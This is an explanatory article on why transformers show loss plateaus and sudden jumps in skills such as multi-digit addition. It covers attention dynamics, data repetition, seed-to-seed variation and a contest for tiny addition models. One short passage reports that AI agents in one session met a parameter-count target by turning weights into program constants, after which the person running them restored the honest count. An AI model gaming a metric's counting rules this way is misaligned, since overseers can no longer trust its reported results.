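Two numbers are enough to follow the learning. One is $w$, which measures how far $W$ has moved towards $W^*$ and should grow from 0 to about $\sqrt d$. The other is $\Delta a$, the lead of the relevant token's attention score over the other scores. Near the start of training, they change at these rates:

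$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\frac{1+\Delta a}{\sqrt d\,T},\qquad \frac{d\,\Delta a}{dt}=\frac{w}{\sqrt d\,T}.$$

Since both numbers start at zero, only $w$ grows at first. Once $w$ is above zero, $\Delta a$ grows too, which makes $w$ grow faster. The solution is $w=\sinh(\lambda t)$ and $\Delta a=\cosh(\lambda t)-1$, with $\lambda = 1/(\sqrt d\,T)$. Doubling $T$ or quadrupling $d$ therefore doubles the time either number takes to reach a given value.

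From these equations, Zucchet and colleagues derive the time it takes for the loss to fall by a fraction $\varepsilon$:

$$t_\varepsilon\approx\frac{\sqrt d\,T}{2}\,\ln\!\left(2\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T\right).$$

The logarithm changes slowly, so the plateau grows roughly as $T\sqrt d$. Their simulations agree closely, with a plateau proportional to $T^{0.99}d^{0.49}$.

The formula is less good at predicting the actual length. For $T=4096$ and $d=64$, it gives about four times the simulated value, because the linear equations miss the final acceleration. The relevant token's share of attention is $\alpha=1/(1+(T-1)e^{-\Delta a})$, which at first grows exponentially with $\Delta a$. If we keep this exponential growth and ignore the small noise terms, the plateau lasts about $1.25\sqrt d\,T$, close to the simulated $1.3\sqrt d\,T$. The same calculation gives the approximate course of the plateau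 for $T=512$ and $d=64$:

| Share of the plateau elapsed | Attention on the relevant token | Fall in loss so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20% | 0% |
| 50% | 0.25% | 0.04% |
| 90% | 0.76% | 0.3% |
| 99% | 5% | 3% |

Nearly all of the fall in loss comes in the last one percent or just after it, although the same equations apply throughout. The loss is a squared error, so all-or-nothing scoring does not cause the drop.

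Once attention starts to rise, the loss is close to $(\sqrt d-\alpha w)^2/2d$. It depends on the product of $\alpha$ and $w$, so improving one of them barely helps while the other is small. Networks without attention also contain such products, because each layer multiplies the output of the one before. Zucchet and colleagues point out that these networks can learn abruptly too, so a sudden drop is not by itself evidence that attention was the obstacle.

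### How repetition shortens the plateau

Zucchet and colleagues added two kinds of repetition to the data. In the first, the relevant token appears $B$ times in the same input. Its share of attention then starts at $B/T$ instead of $1/T$, which divides the length of the plateau by about $B$.

In the second, the relevant token is one special vector with probability $p$ and a random vector otherwise. The plateau is then proportional to

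$$\frac{\sqrt d\,T}{\sqrt{p^2d+(1-p)^2}}.$$

For $d=64$ and $p=0.5$, the divisor is $\sqrt{16.25}$, so the plateau is about a quarter as long. At $p=0.1$, the divisor is only 1.2.

The special vector helps because the model can quickly learn the correct output for that vector. This gives the model a signal about where to attend, and attending to the right position helps with every other vector too. The model leaves the plateau earlier even when the test data contains no repetition.

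Repeating examples can hinder learning later in training. At $p=0.5$, half of the examples contain no information about how to handle other vectors, so the model takes longer to learn the task fully. At $p=1$, the plateau is only an eighth as long, but the model never learns to handle any vector except the special one. Larger transformers can also overfit the repeated data.

The formulas are only a rough guide to ordinary transformers. In a two-layer model trained with Adam, a widely used optimiser, the plateau was proportional to $d^{1.29}(T/B)^{0.80}$, so doubling $B$ shortened it by 43% instead of 50%. Showing a special vector more often also shortened the plateau, but no simple formula fitted the results. On the hardest versions of the task, plain gradient descent took up to almost 100 times as long as Adam.

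Zucchet and colleagues saw the same trade-off in a memory task where a model reads pairs of symbols and must then give the partner of one of them. Repeating the relevant pair within an input made the skill appear up to four times as fast, and asking about certain symbols more often made it appear up to twice as fast. But if a pair appears several times, the model can succeed by giving the most frequent partner in the list, which fails when no pair repeats.

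The data can also affect the number of drops. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) generated sequences in which the next symbol depended on three groups of earlier positions, some more strongly than others. All three attention heads first settled on the most influential group. One head then moved to the second group, and later another moved to the third. When the researchers made the groups equally influential, the loss fell in two stages instead of three. The differences in influence between the groups therefore determined how clearly the drops were separated. With smaller training sets, the models completed fewer stages.

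### Better results from fewer distinct examples

In *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, Charton and Julia Kempe tested the effect of repetition on learning arithmetic by keeping the total number of training examples fixed and varying how many were distinct. One task was the GCD problem in base 1000, and the other was to multiply two numbers up to a million and give the remainder after division by 67. The models had 35 million weights, and the GCD results are averages over five models.

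| Distinct examples | GCDs correct out of 100 (about 1 billion examples in total) | Multiplication: average accuracy (600 million in total) | Multiplication: runs reaching 50% | Multiplication: runs reaching 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 21 | 1.6% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 5 million | 38 | 3.8% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 62 | 40.4% | 13 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 60 | 59.5% | 22 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
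| 100 million | 37 | 5.4% | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Always new | 27 | 3.0% | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Multiplication has an upper threshold for the number of distinct examples as well as the usual lower one. Accuracy collapses between 50 and 100 million distinct examples because the total number of training examples is fixed, so those in a larger set are repeated less often. Each example appears 12 times on average in the 50-million set and 6 times in the 100-million set. When Charton and Kempe extended training to 2 billion examples, 5 of 19 models with 100 million distinct examples reached 99% accuracy, while none of the models trained on new examples did.

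Individual runs learned multiplication in sudden steps, with accuracy plateaus at about 51% and 99%, so hardly any model scores near an average such as 59.5%. The lower plateau matches the accuracy expected of a model that always recognises a remainder of 0, which occurs in 3% of cases, and narrows every other answer down to two equally likely candidates.

Too few distinct examples also cause failure. After 30 million training examples, the GCD models with 1 or 5 million distinct pairs were ahead, with 20 correct GCDs against 13 for the others. But the 1-million models soon overfitted and stopped at 21. On a different problem, the outcome depended on the random seed. Ten models were trained to find the eigenvalues of small matrices (numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space), each with 200,000 distinct examples and differing only in their seed. Six began to overfit before their accuracy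 could jump, and stayed at about 2%. In the other four, accuracy jumped first and reached over 95%.

Charton and Kempe mixed a small repeated set into a large one to get the early benefit of repetition without the overfitting. From 100 million GCD examples, they picked 50,000 at random and drew a quarter of the training data from these. Over 600 million training examples, each of the 50,000 appeared about 3,000 times and each of the others 4.5 times. The models learned 69 GCDs on average, compared with 27 when all examples were equally frequent. For multiplication, 15 of 26 runs reached 99% when a repeated set was mixed into otherwise new data, compared with none of 30 without it.

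Repetition also affected the model size needed. Earlier work had needed eight layers to find the eigenvalues of 10×10 matrices. When trained on repeated data, 4 of 30 four-layer models learned the task, while none of the five trained on new matrices did. The success rate was low, but a skill that seems to require a larger model may depend on how the data is presented.

### Why random repeats might help

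The choice of repeated examples made little difference. Charton and Kempe tried repeating small numbers, large GCDs and several other selections, and none did much better than a random choice. Replacing the repeated set with new examples after every 10 to 100 uses did not help either. Mixing repeated examples with the rest within each batch of 64 did matter. When each batch contained only one kind, the GCD models never got more than 15 GCDs right and the multiplication models failed.

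Zucchet and colleagues' model offers one explanation for this, since any repeated vector can give attention its first useful signal. The repeated examples in that model have correct answers, but correct answers may not be necessary. In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) found that training on a small set with random answers gave a speed-up comparable to that from correct answers.

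They also found that a smaller training set can speed up learning even when its examples aren't repeated more often. In one task, the answer was the product of 6 unknown bits out of 20, each bit being 1 or −1. They trained simple networks without attention on the whole training set at every step, so each example was used once per step regardless of the set's size. Learning took 1,500 steps with 16,384 examples and more than 2,000 with the full set of about a million. Each step on the full set also took more computation, so training on the small set took roughly 100 times less overall.

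Liu and colleagues attribute the small set's advantage to accidental patterns in its random sample. Fitting these patterns makes the output layer's weights grow, which strengthens the training signal to the layer below, where the useful features have to form. As in the attention model, two parts of the network slow each other's learning, and the accidental patterns help one of them start. When the researchers adjusted the layers' starting weights or learning rates directly, most of the small set's advantage disappeared.

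This complicates the claim that data explains when a skill appears. The choice of data clearly changed the timing, but a different initialisation could have much the same effect, and the helpful data didn't need to contain any information about the task.

Repeating training data has mixed effects on language models. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that extra passes over a few worked solutions improved already trained models more reliably than adding new solutions did. Solutions with wrong final answers often worked as well as correct ones, or better. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) studies models trained from scratch on web text and treats repeated documents as harmful and a waste of computation.

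### What changes while the loss is flat

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Pulkit Gopalani and Wei Hu examined the internals of a one-layer transformer during a plateau. The model receives 16 numbers and must output the first number followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. For an input starting 3, 5, 9, the output starts 3, 8, 14. Each training step used 256 new sequences, so the model could not memorise the answers.

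During the plateau, the model learned to copy the first number but mostly repeated a single number in the remaining places. Within about 50 steps, roughly 80% of the numbers it output were the same as the number that followed. The internal vectors at different output positions also became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means the same direction, so the network hardly distinguished between positions that needed different answers.

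However, the share of the model's attention on the correct inputs rose gradually from near zero to about 0.8 over the run, including a clear increase between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely falling. The trigonometric circuit similarly formed gradually before grokking, but in that case the training loss was flat because the network had already memorised its examples, while here the loss is flat at a high value because the model has not yet learned the task.

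Gopalani and Hu then changed the attention to test whether it was slowing the model's learning. Multiplying the attention on the correct inputs by 10 shortened the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened it. When they gave a new model the embeddings and attention weights of a trained one, it learned the rest without a significant plateau. Copying the trained model's feed-forward network, which processes each position separately, did not remove the plateau, and neither did copying only the embeddings.

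Zucchet and colleagues' equations give a similar asymmetry. $W$ can learn without a plateau if attention is right from the start, but attention still has to grow from $1/T$ even if $W$ is right from the start. The resulting plateau lasts for a time of about $T$, which is shorter than $1.25\sqrt d\,T$.

Whether the loss plateaus also depends on the task. When the correct output was the first number repeated 16 times, the loss fell without a noticeable plateau. Repetitive outputs are easy to learn, which may be why models produce them while they are stuck. Language models go through a similar phase very early in training. In OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion weights, the average similarity between internal vectors fell from 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 by step 600.

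### Giving an earlier model later attention patterns

Baherwani and colleagues used the Pythia language models, whose developers saved copies throughout training, to test the role of attention. Models of the same size trained with different random seeds learned to continue a repeated sequence at different times. For each training run, the researchers took the first saved copy that gave the right answer and the copy before it, usually 1,000 steps earlier. They recorded the later copy's attention patterns on the test prompt and imposed some of them on the earlier copy, leaving its weights unchanged.

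Transferring the patterns of 16 attention heads recovered most of the difference in the probability of the right token. No single head was enough, because copying requires one head that attends to the previous token and another that finds the matching place earlier in the text. The method also worked on three other tasks, including one where the model must work out which of two people in a sentence received something.

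This is good evidence that attention was the main thing missing just before the jump. It doesn't show that the rest of the network had been ready for most of the plateau, because the experiment put the patterns into a copy of the model saved shortly before the jump. The 16 heads were also the ones that had helped most on that prompt when tested individually. Performance on different prompts for the same skill could jump at different times, and in the models with 410 million weights, two prompts shared on average only about 6 of their 16 most helpful heads, though that is about five times the overlap expected by chance.

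In artificial tasks, the researchers knew the correct pattern in advance and could supply it from the start. One task was to predict how rows of cells evolve. With 512 cells per row, the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased attention towards the relevant cells, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps, regardless of row length. Changing the number of possible rules had little effect on the plateau in most cases, so the main difficulty was finding the relevant cells.

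Their task with 16 input bits shows a limit of the one-token model. Each output bit indicates whether the number of 1s among certain input bits is odd or even. In Zucchet and colleagues' task, additional copies of the relevant token shorten the plateau. In the 16-bit task, however, learning was hardest when about half of the bits mattered, because the model has to combine all the relevant bits before its predictions improve. Learning was easy when only one bit mattered, and also when all of them did, since evenly spread attention is then already correct.

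Baherwani and colleagues also trained models with 160 million weights on artificial bracket sequences or cell patterns before training them on ordinary text. These models tended to learn to complete a repeated word earlier, but they did not consistently get better at continuing a numbered list. The researchers advise caution because they used only four seeds and the timing varies a lot between runs.

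### What applies to multi-digit addition

Gopalani and Hu's model for adding numbers of up to four digits had the same kind of plateau, with repetitive outputs and nearly parallel internal vectors. After the loss dropped, the model attended mainly to the input digits needed for the next answer digit and, to a lesser extent, to the digits just before them. But Gopalani and Hu report attention interventions only for the sums of neighbouring pairs. So for multi-digit addition, there is evidence that attention changes along with the loss, but no direct evidence that slow learning of attention causes the plateau.

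The formula for one relevant token can't simply be applied to sums, because a three-digit sum has only about a dozen characters, so $T$ is small. The difficulty more likely comes from having to combine several digits, as in the task with 16 bits, since finding only one of the digits it needs doesn't help a model predict the units digit of the answer. The models in *Shattered Compositionality* that never learned the units digit differed from the successful ones in how they represented positions. That difference would make sense if attention had trouble finding the right column, but nobody has tested this explanation.

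The loss can also stay flat for longer on some parts of a calculation than on others. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) divides the multiplication of a five-digit number by a single digit into subtasks, according to what each answer digit requires, such as using a carry. The losses for these subtasks fall one after another.

The closest test of how format affects such plateaus is on multiplication. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers without intermediate steps. With digits packed together, the model got 1% of the products exactly right, and the middle digits never improved much. With a space between neighbouring digits, three seeds reached 78%, 80% and 89%. These models learned the outer digits first and finished with the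 middle digits, which depend on the most pairs of input digits and on the largest carries.

In the spaced format, the model predicts each digit after the first from the position of the space before it. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that this helps because that position doesn't also have to represent a digit. To test what it contained, they replaced the internal vector at one such space with the vector from another multiplication that had a different carry. In up to 84% of cases for one middle column, the model then wrote the digit that the other carry would have produced. This shows where the trained model holds the carry, or the column total that includes it, but not whether that information formed gradually during the plateau. The reason for the large gap between the spaced and packed formats remains uncertain, because the spaces also give the network more positions to compute in and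 the packed format had only one run.

The repetition result closest to ordinary addition comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained two-layer transformers on modular addition, with the inputs written as several digits and the answer as a single token. The models learned faster when training began on a small subset and moved on to larger ones. The experiments by Lee and colleagues can't show whether ordinary addition benefits in the same way. They repeated sets of up to 10,000 sums thousands of times, whereas the best single sets in Charton and Kempe's experiments had 25 to 50 million examples, each repeated 12 to 42 times.

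## Longer additions and differences between random seeds

Charton and Kempe's ten eigenvalue models split into clear failures and clear successes, although they differed only in their random seed. Most graphs of ability against model size plot one run per size, so they can't show such a split. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026), Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues trained 200 models at each of 14 sizes to see how much of a sudden jump with size is due to chance. Their main task was length generalisation, which here means adding numbers longer than any in the training data. (Rosie Zhao is not the Xingyu Zhao of *Shattered Compositionality*.)

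### Labelling the digits

Lee and colleagues' models failed on sums just one digit longer than those in training. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024) divides the problem into finding the right pair of digits and then adding them with the carry. Adding is easier because there are only a few possible cases. Finding the digits gets harder in longer numbers, and models often pick a neighbouring digit instead.

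Index hints help with this by putting a label in front of each digit. For example, 42+39=81 becomes a4b2+a3b9=a8b1, and the model can match the two digits labelled b. Zhou and colleagues combined these labels with reversed digits. They took the labels in order from a list of 102 symbols, starting at a random place each time, so over many examples even short sums used every symbol.

With this format and a suitable way of representing positions, the best of ten models trained on up to 40 digits got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right. All ten had training losses close to zero and were perfect on the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. To separate the effects of starting weights and data order, Zhou and colleagues combined three sets of starting weights with five orders of the training data. The order made a large difference even with the same starting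 weights, although some starting weights did well in almost any order.

The length of the sums in the training data also affected how far models could extend to longer ones. Models trained on up to 10 digits did not extend to longer sums. Those trained on up to 20 digits extended to 25, those trained on up to 30 extended to 45, and those trained on up to 40 extended to 100. A larger number of examples can't explain this, because the 10-digit training set had four times as many as the 40-digit one.

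Zhou and colleagues found that training loss fell sharply at one point with reversed digits but gradually with plain digits, for every position encoding they tried. Since loss is a continuous score, this is fairly direct evidence that the data format can change how suddenly a model improves during training.

In *Extrapolation by Association*, related tasks helped models with longer sums for only some of the five seeds. Every run used the same dataset, so the starting weights determined which runs succeeded. Long examples of an unrelated task, copying the first number, did not help, so it was the related tasks that made the longer sums possible.

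### Two hundred runs at each size

Rosie Zhao and colleagues varied the width of their models in one series and the depth in another. Models in the first series had six layers and 1 to 12 attention heads per layer, with each extra head making the network wider. Models in the second had eight heads per layer and 1 to 12 layers. The models ranged from roughly 0.3 million to 42 million weights.

Each model trained for 30,000 steps on reversed sums with index hints, with lengths uniformly distributed from 1 to 35 digits. The researchers tested the models on 64,000 sums of 40 digits, using exact match, and counted a run as successful if its accuracy was above 20%.

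The smallest models could not add 40-digit numbers. At many larger sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one scoring near zero and the other scoring high. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and their average score rose gradually, except in the step from two layers to three. The most common score, however, jumped from low to high between two neighbouring sizes. Some runs failed even at the largest sizes.

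### What one run per size can show

A gradual change in the probability of success can produce a jump in scores, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are four model sizes, failed runs always score zero, and successful runs score somewhat higher as the models grow.

| | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Score of a successful run | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
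| Most common score | 0% | 0% | 70% | 80% |
| Average over many runs | 10% | 24% | 42% | 64% |

The average score rises steadily, while the most common score jumps by 70 points between sizes 2 and 3. The jump occurs only because the chance of success passes one half between those sizes.

If a researcher trains only one model of each size, the scores stay at zero and then jump once in about 54% of cases. In about 39%, a larger model fails after a smaller one has succeeded, so the graph goes down as well as up. All four runs succeed in 4% of cases, which gives a straight line, and all four fail in another 4%.

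Rosie Zhao and colleagues measured the shape of such curves with two scores from earlier work on BIG-Bench. If $d_i$ is the change in performance from one size to the next, and $I$ is the difference between the highest and lowest performance (with a minus sign if the highest comes first), then

$$\text{linearity}=\frac{I}{\sqrt{\text{mean of } d_i^2}},\qquad \text{breakthroughness}=\frac{I}{\sqrt{\text{median of } d_i^2}}.$$

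A single large jump raises the mean of the squared changes but hardly affects the median, so it gives a high breakthroughness. Three possible outcomes from the invented example give very different values:

| Scores at the four sizes | Probability | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 70, 80 | 23% | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 50, 60, 70, 80 | 4% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0, 60, 0, 80 | 10% | 1.2 | 1.3 |

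The real experiments produced similar contrasts. On a second task, counting upwards from one number to another, the curve for seed 93 had a sharp jump and the curve for seed 205 was nearly straight. Rosie Zhao and colleagues picked these two as the most extreme of 250 seeds, so they show that both shapes can occur but not how often. Two model sizes with the same seed number don't have meaningfully corresponding starting weights, so each curve is in effect a series of independent draws, one per size.

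GPT-3's arithmetic results come from one model of each size, so they can't show how often another model with 13 billion weights would have made the same jump in accuracy. A few more runs would give only a rough estimate. If the true chance of success is 50%, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points with ten runs and 7 points with 200.

Chance can also make larger models look worse. In the counting task, models trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and had to continue to 60 in the test. As the researchers widened four-layer models, average accuracy fell and then rose, but the average among successful runs (those above 50%) kept improving. The overall average dipped because a smaller share of runs succeeded, so a graph of that average alone would mislead readers about what had got worse.

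An earlier workshop version, *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao et al., 2024), reported that extra depth mainly made success more likely, while extra width mainly improved the models that succeeded. This distinction is less clear in the later addition results, where both the share of successful models and their average score rose with either depth or width.

### The largest loss on any token

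A 40-digit answer counts as wrong if a single digit is wrong, so these results invite Schaeffer and colleagues' objection that exact match can turn smooth progress into a jump. Rosie Zhao and colleagues therefore also used a continuous score. For each test sum, they computed the loss on every token, given the correct tokens before it, and kept only the largest. They then averaged this worst-token loss over the test set $X$:

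$$\text{error}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\max_i L_i(x),$$

where $L_i(x)$ is the loss on token $i$ of sum $x$.

Suppose one model assigns a probability of 0.99 to every correct digit of a 40-digit answer. Its worst-token loss is 0.01. Another model also assigns 0.99 to 39 of the correct digits but only 0.1 to the remaining one, so its worst-token loss is 2.30. The average loss over all 40 digits is 0.01 for the first model and 0.07 for the second, so the average makes a model that usually gets the sum wrong look nearly as good as one that usually gets it right.

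The worst-token loss picks out the weakest digit, as exact match does, but it does not exaggerate changes as much. If every token's loss changes by at most 0.1, the largest loss also changes by at most 0.1. Exact match is roughly $p^n$, which changes about $n$ times as fast as $p$ when $p$ is near 1.

The addition models still formed two clusters under this score, most clearly at sizes where both successes and failures were common. The clusters also appeared when the researchers used the lowest probability assigned to any correct token. All-or-nothing scoring therefore does not explain the split. In the counting task, the failed runs were more spread out. Among two-layer models, where only about a quarter of runs failed, the losses of the failed runs formed a broad hump instead of a distinct peak.

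In a plain-language summary of *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* for the machine-learning conference ICML, the researchers write that "the switch isn't really sudden at all". This is true of the chance of success, which grows gradually with model size. But the paper also describes the jumps between individual models as real, because a model in the upper cluster has learned something that a model in the lower cluster has not. Both statements fit the data, and neither is about how quickly a single model learns during training.

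### When the first successes appear

The distribution of results changes abruptly at one point. Rosie Zhao and colleagues compared the scores at each model size with those at the largest size, using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the scores in one set would have to shift to match those in the other. The distance fell sharply when the models reached three layers or two heads, because a cluster of highly successful runs appeared there. After that, the distribution changed gradually.

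They interpret this point as the minimum capacity for the task. It is well below the size at which most runs succeeded. A researcher with one run per size would probably notice the ability only at the larger size and might conclude that smaller models could not learn it.

The exact minimum number of layers needed for addition is uncertain. In the main text, the shallowest successful addition models have three layers, but an appendix lists two-layer models among those with the clearest two clusters. The paper's best evidence that one layer is too few comes from counting, not addition. One-layer models of every width counted almost perfectly up to the trained length, but all failed at twice that length.

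A lack of successes in 200 runs also doesn't rule out a small chance of success. If the true chance were 1.5%, all 200 runs would still fail about 5% of the time. Some sizes below the apparent minimum might therefore succeed very rarely. The steps between sizes are also large at this end of the range. Going from one head to two doubles the width of the network and roughly quadruples its weights, so a change that looks abrupt might be more gradual if intermediate widths were available.

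### Changing the share of task data

The addition experiments keep the training distribution fixed, so they can't show whether different data would change the chance of success. Rosie Zhao and colleagues varied the data in a separate experiment with Qwen2.5, a family of open language models. They tested performance on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects.

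Training a language model from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so each run started from the same finished model with 0.5 billion weights. Each run replaced the model's last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, then trained the whole network on a mixture of news text and MMLU training questions. There were 80 runs for each mixture, each with different random replacement weights.

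| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | Results of the 0.5-billion-weight model |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most runs score near 0% |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| More than 20% | All runs score around 25% or above |

Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a score near zero means that the model doesn't produce a valid answer. The runs differ mainly in whether the model gains the ability to answer in the required format. Models that score well above 25% have also recovered some of their knowledge, but the new training didn't fully restore the original model's score of 39.5%.

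The two clusters at 10% also appeared in the loss. In a statistical test for multiple peaks, the probability that a single-peaked distribution would look this divided was below 0.001. In some mixtures, failed runs with accuracy near zero also formed separate groups by loss.

This is good evidence that training data can change the chance that a skill appears, since the model's size stayed the same. With one run per mixture, the skill could seem to appear suddenly at 10% or only at 20%, depending on the seed. The seed might also affect the apparent sample threshold for reversed three-digit sums, but checking this would take many runs at each dataset size between 1,000 and 4,000 examples. The experiment doesn't show whether the share of questions or their total number matters more, because a larger share also means more questions when the total amount of data stays the same.

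The larger Qwen model, with 1.5 billion weights, scored around 25% or above in every run with 10% MMLU data, and its scores formed two clusters only when the share of MMLU data was much lower. Rosie Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the model's size. However, the larger model went through its training data five times and the smaller one only twice, so some of the difference may come from longer training.

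Replacing two parts of a trained network is also different from starting with random weights throughout. All 80 runs shared most of their initial weights, which may have preserved much of what the model had already learned about answering questions. The results show how reliably a damaged model recovers a skill, which may be easier or harder than learning it for the first time.

### Ordinary test scores vary less

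Length generalisation is a special case because the training data does not determine how a model should add longer numbers. Many methods correctly add numbers of up to 35 digits, but only some of them also work for 40 digits. Models can therefore fit the training data equally well and still perform differently in the test, and which method a model learns can depend on chance.

In a grammar task from Rosie Zhao and colleagues' paper, small models learned to turn statements into questions. The training questions fit two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main clause's auxiliary verb. The test included statements such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where only the second rule gives a correct question. A model that has learned the first rule gets almost all of these sentences wrong, while one that has learned the second gets almost all of them right. The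 results again depended strongly on the seed.

Ordinary benchmarks, which average over many questions, vary much less. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 Pythia language models trained from scratch, ten at each of five sizes. Accuracy was generally similar across seeds, except in two runs at the largest size whose loss spiked suddenly during training. However, models with similar accuracy often got different questions right. On a scale where 0 means agreement by chance and 1 means perfect agreement, two runs of the same size typically scored about 0.5.

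Baherwani and colleagues used the same family of models and found that the timing of single skills varied with the seed. The two findings are compatible, because an average over many questions can stay nearly constant even if each run has learned different skills. But we can't assume that every score with a jump comes from two clusters, or that ordinary addition within the trained lengths depends on chance as much as 40-digit sums do.

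Larger models are not always more reliable. Zhou and colleagues compared models with 25 million and 268 million weights on sums much longer than those in training, and results did not vary noticeably less between runs of the larger model. One model with 5 million weights reached 80% on 100-digit sums, better than the largest model. Zhou and colleagues did far fewer runs per size than Rosie Zhao and colleagues, and tested sums up to 2.5 times as long as those in training, compared with about 1.1 times in Rosie Zhao and colleagues' tests. The gradual gains from size may therefore apply only to sums slightly longer than those in training, or only to models smaller than the ones Zhou and colleagues compared.

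The design of the network can change how much results vary between seeds while barely changing the average. Goo, Yun and Jung (2026), in *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization*, trained networks to keep a running sum modulo 5 over sequences of up to 40 numbers, then tested them on 80. The networks combine attention with a memory that updates at every step. Across seven seeds, the basic version averaged 69% with a standard deviation of 22 points. A version with an extra attention operation averaged 71%, with a standard deviation of only 8 points. Switching off the extra operation after training hardly changed the results, so it mainly affected what the network learned during training.

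## The smallest transformers that learn ten-digit addition

Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained 200 models at each size to measure how often they succeed. AdderBoard, a public contest to build the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers, requires only one success. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a co-author of Lee and colleagues' study of data formats, started the contest in February 2026 after asking two AI coding agents to train the smallest such model they could. Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters, and Codex produced one with 1,644. By April, contestants had models with fewer than 100 parameters.

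### Rules and records

To qualify, a model must contain at least one attention layer and write its answer one token at a time. The code that runs it must be generic enough to work for a different task with different weights. Contestants may reverse the digits or use another fixed format. The model must get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums exactly right. The official test also includes ten edge cases, such as sums with the longest possible carry chains. A number that the network uses in several places counts as one parameter, and fixed position codes don't count.

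The contest has two categories. In one, a general-purpose algorithm must learn the weights from data. In the other, contestants set the weights by hand, which proves that a network can represent addition but not that training would find those weights.

In April 2026, the smallest trained model on the leaderboard had 62 parameters, and the smallest hand-set model had 10. The leaderboard didn't include a 57-parameter trained model that *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) had described in March. In October, *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reported a hand-set model with five parameters, which an AI agent had designed from the contest rules in eight minutes for about a dollar.

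### How five parameters can be enough

Ganesan's five-parameter model writes the units digit first. Like the trained networks for modular addition, it represents digits as angles, with each digit a multiple of 36°. One attention head averages the two digits in the current column, and the model doubles the result. For 8 and 7, this gives 15 steps of 36°, which is the same direction as 5 steps because ten steps make a full circle.

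A second head finds the carry by comparing the previous column's digit sum with the digit the model has just written. If that column produced a carry, the difference is 9 or 10. Otherwise it is −1 or 0. For 128+367=495, the differences are:

| Column | Sum of the two digits | Digit written | Difference | Carry to the next column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 15 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| Tens | 8 | 9 | −1 | 0 |
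| Hundreds | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The model therefore only ever has to look back one column, however long the carry chain.

A model with hand-set weights can also write answers in the plain format. In *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, Alex Litzenberger describes a 36-parameter network that stores the whole sum as a single number. Its attention scales each digit by the right power of ten, and the network then outputs the answer starting with the highest digit. Litzenberger doubts that training could find this solution. The sum needs at least 11 decimal digits of precision, while ordinary 32-bit numbers have about seven, and the very large output scores would probably make training unstable.

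The records depend heavily on the counting rules. Litzenberger's network has 95 nonzero weights, but its count of 36 leaves out those that only copy a value. A nine-parameter version in *TinyAdder* generates many weights from a few numbers, which a comment in the code describes as "pushing the rules". In a later session, Ganesan's agents reduced the count to one parameter by turning the other four into constants in the program. Ganesan then counted constants that act as weights, which brought the total back to five. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* describes a separate contest with the same task, in which frozen weights also count.

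### What the gap between the records means

Zarechnev compares the 57-parameter trained model with hand-set models of 36 to 40 parameters, a ratio of about 1.4, and attributes the gap to not knowing the solution in advance. But the ratio is 5.7 for the ten-parameter model and 11 for Ganesan's. Nobody has proved a lower limit for either category, so smaller models may be possible in both.

The hand-set models show that addition requires very few parameters, so the size of the task can't be the reason when a trained model with several hundred parameters fails. The model's design may be unable to express a compact solution, or training may not find one.

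### How rare long carries are

Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 add up to 10 or more and start a carry. Ten pairs add up to exactly 9 and pass on a carry that arrives from the right. The other 45 stop it. In 9999999999+1, a carry starts in the units and passes through all ten columns. The probability of such a carry in a random sum is

$$0.45\times0.1^9=4.5\times10^{-10},$$

or about one in 2.2 billion. A run of 60,000 steps with 1,000 random sums each would have less than a 3% chance of including even one.

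Long carries are just as rare in the random part of the test, so a model can score well without handling them. Suppose a model adds each column correctly but works out the incoming carry from only a few columns to the right, and assumes that no carry arrives from further away. On random sums it would get these scores, counting 11 digits per answer:

| Columns to the right that the model uses | Digits right | Sums exactly right |
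|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 0.25% |
| 1 | 96% | 65% |
| 2 | 99.6% | 96.4% |
| 3 | 99.97% | 99.7% |

A model that uses three columns would qualify for AdderBoard even though it fails whenever a carry must pass through three columns that each add up to 9. It would get some of the ten edge cases wrong, but there are too few of them to bring its score below 99%.

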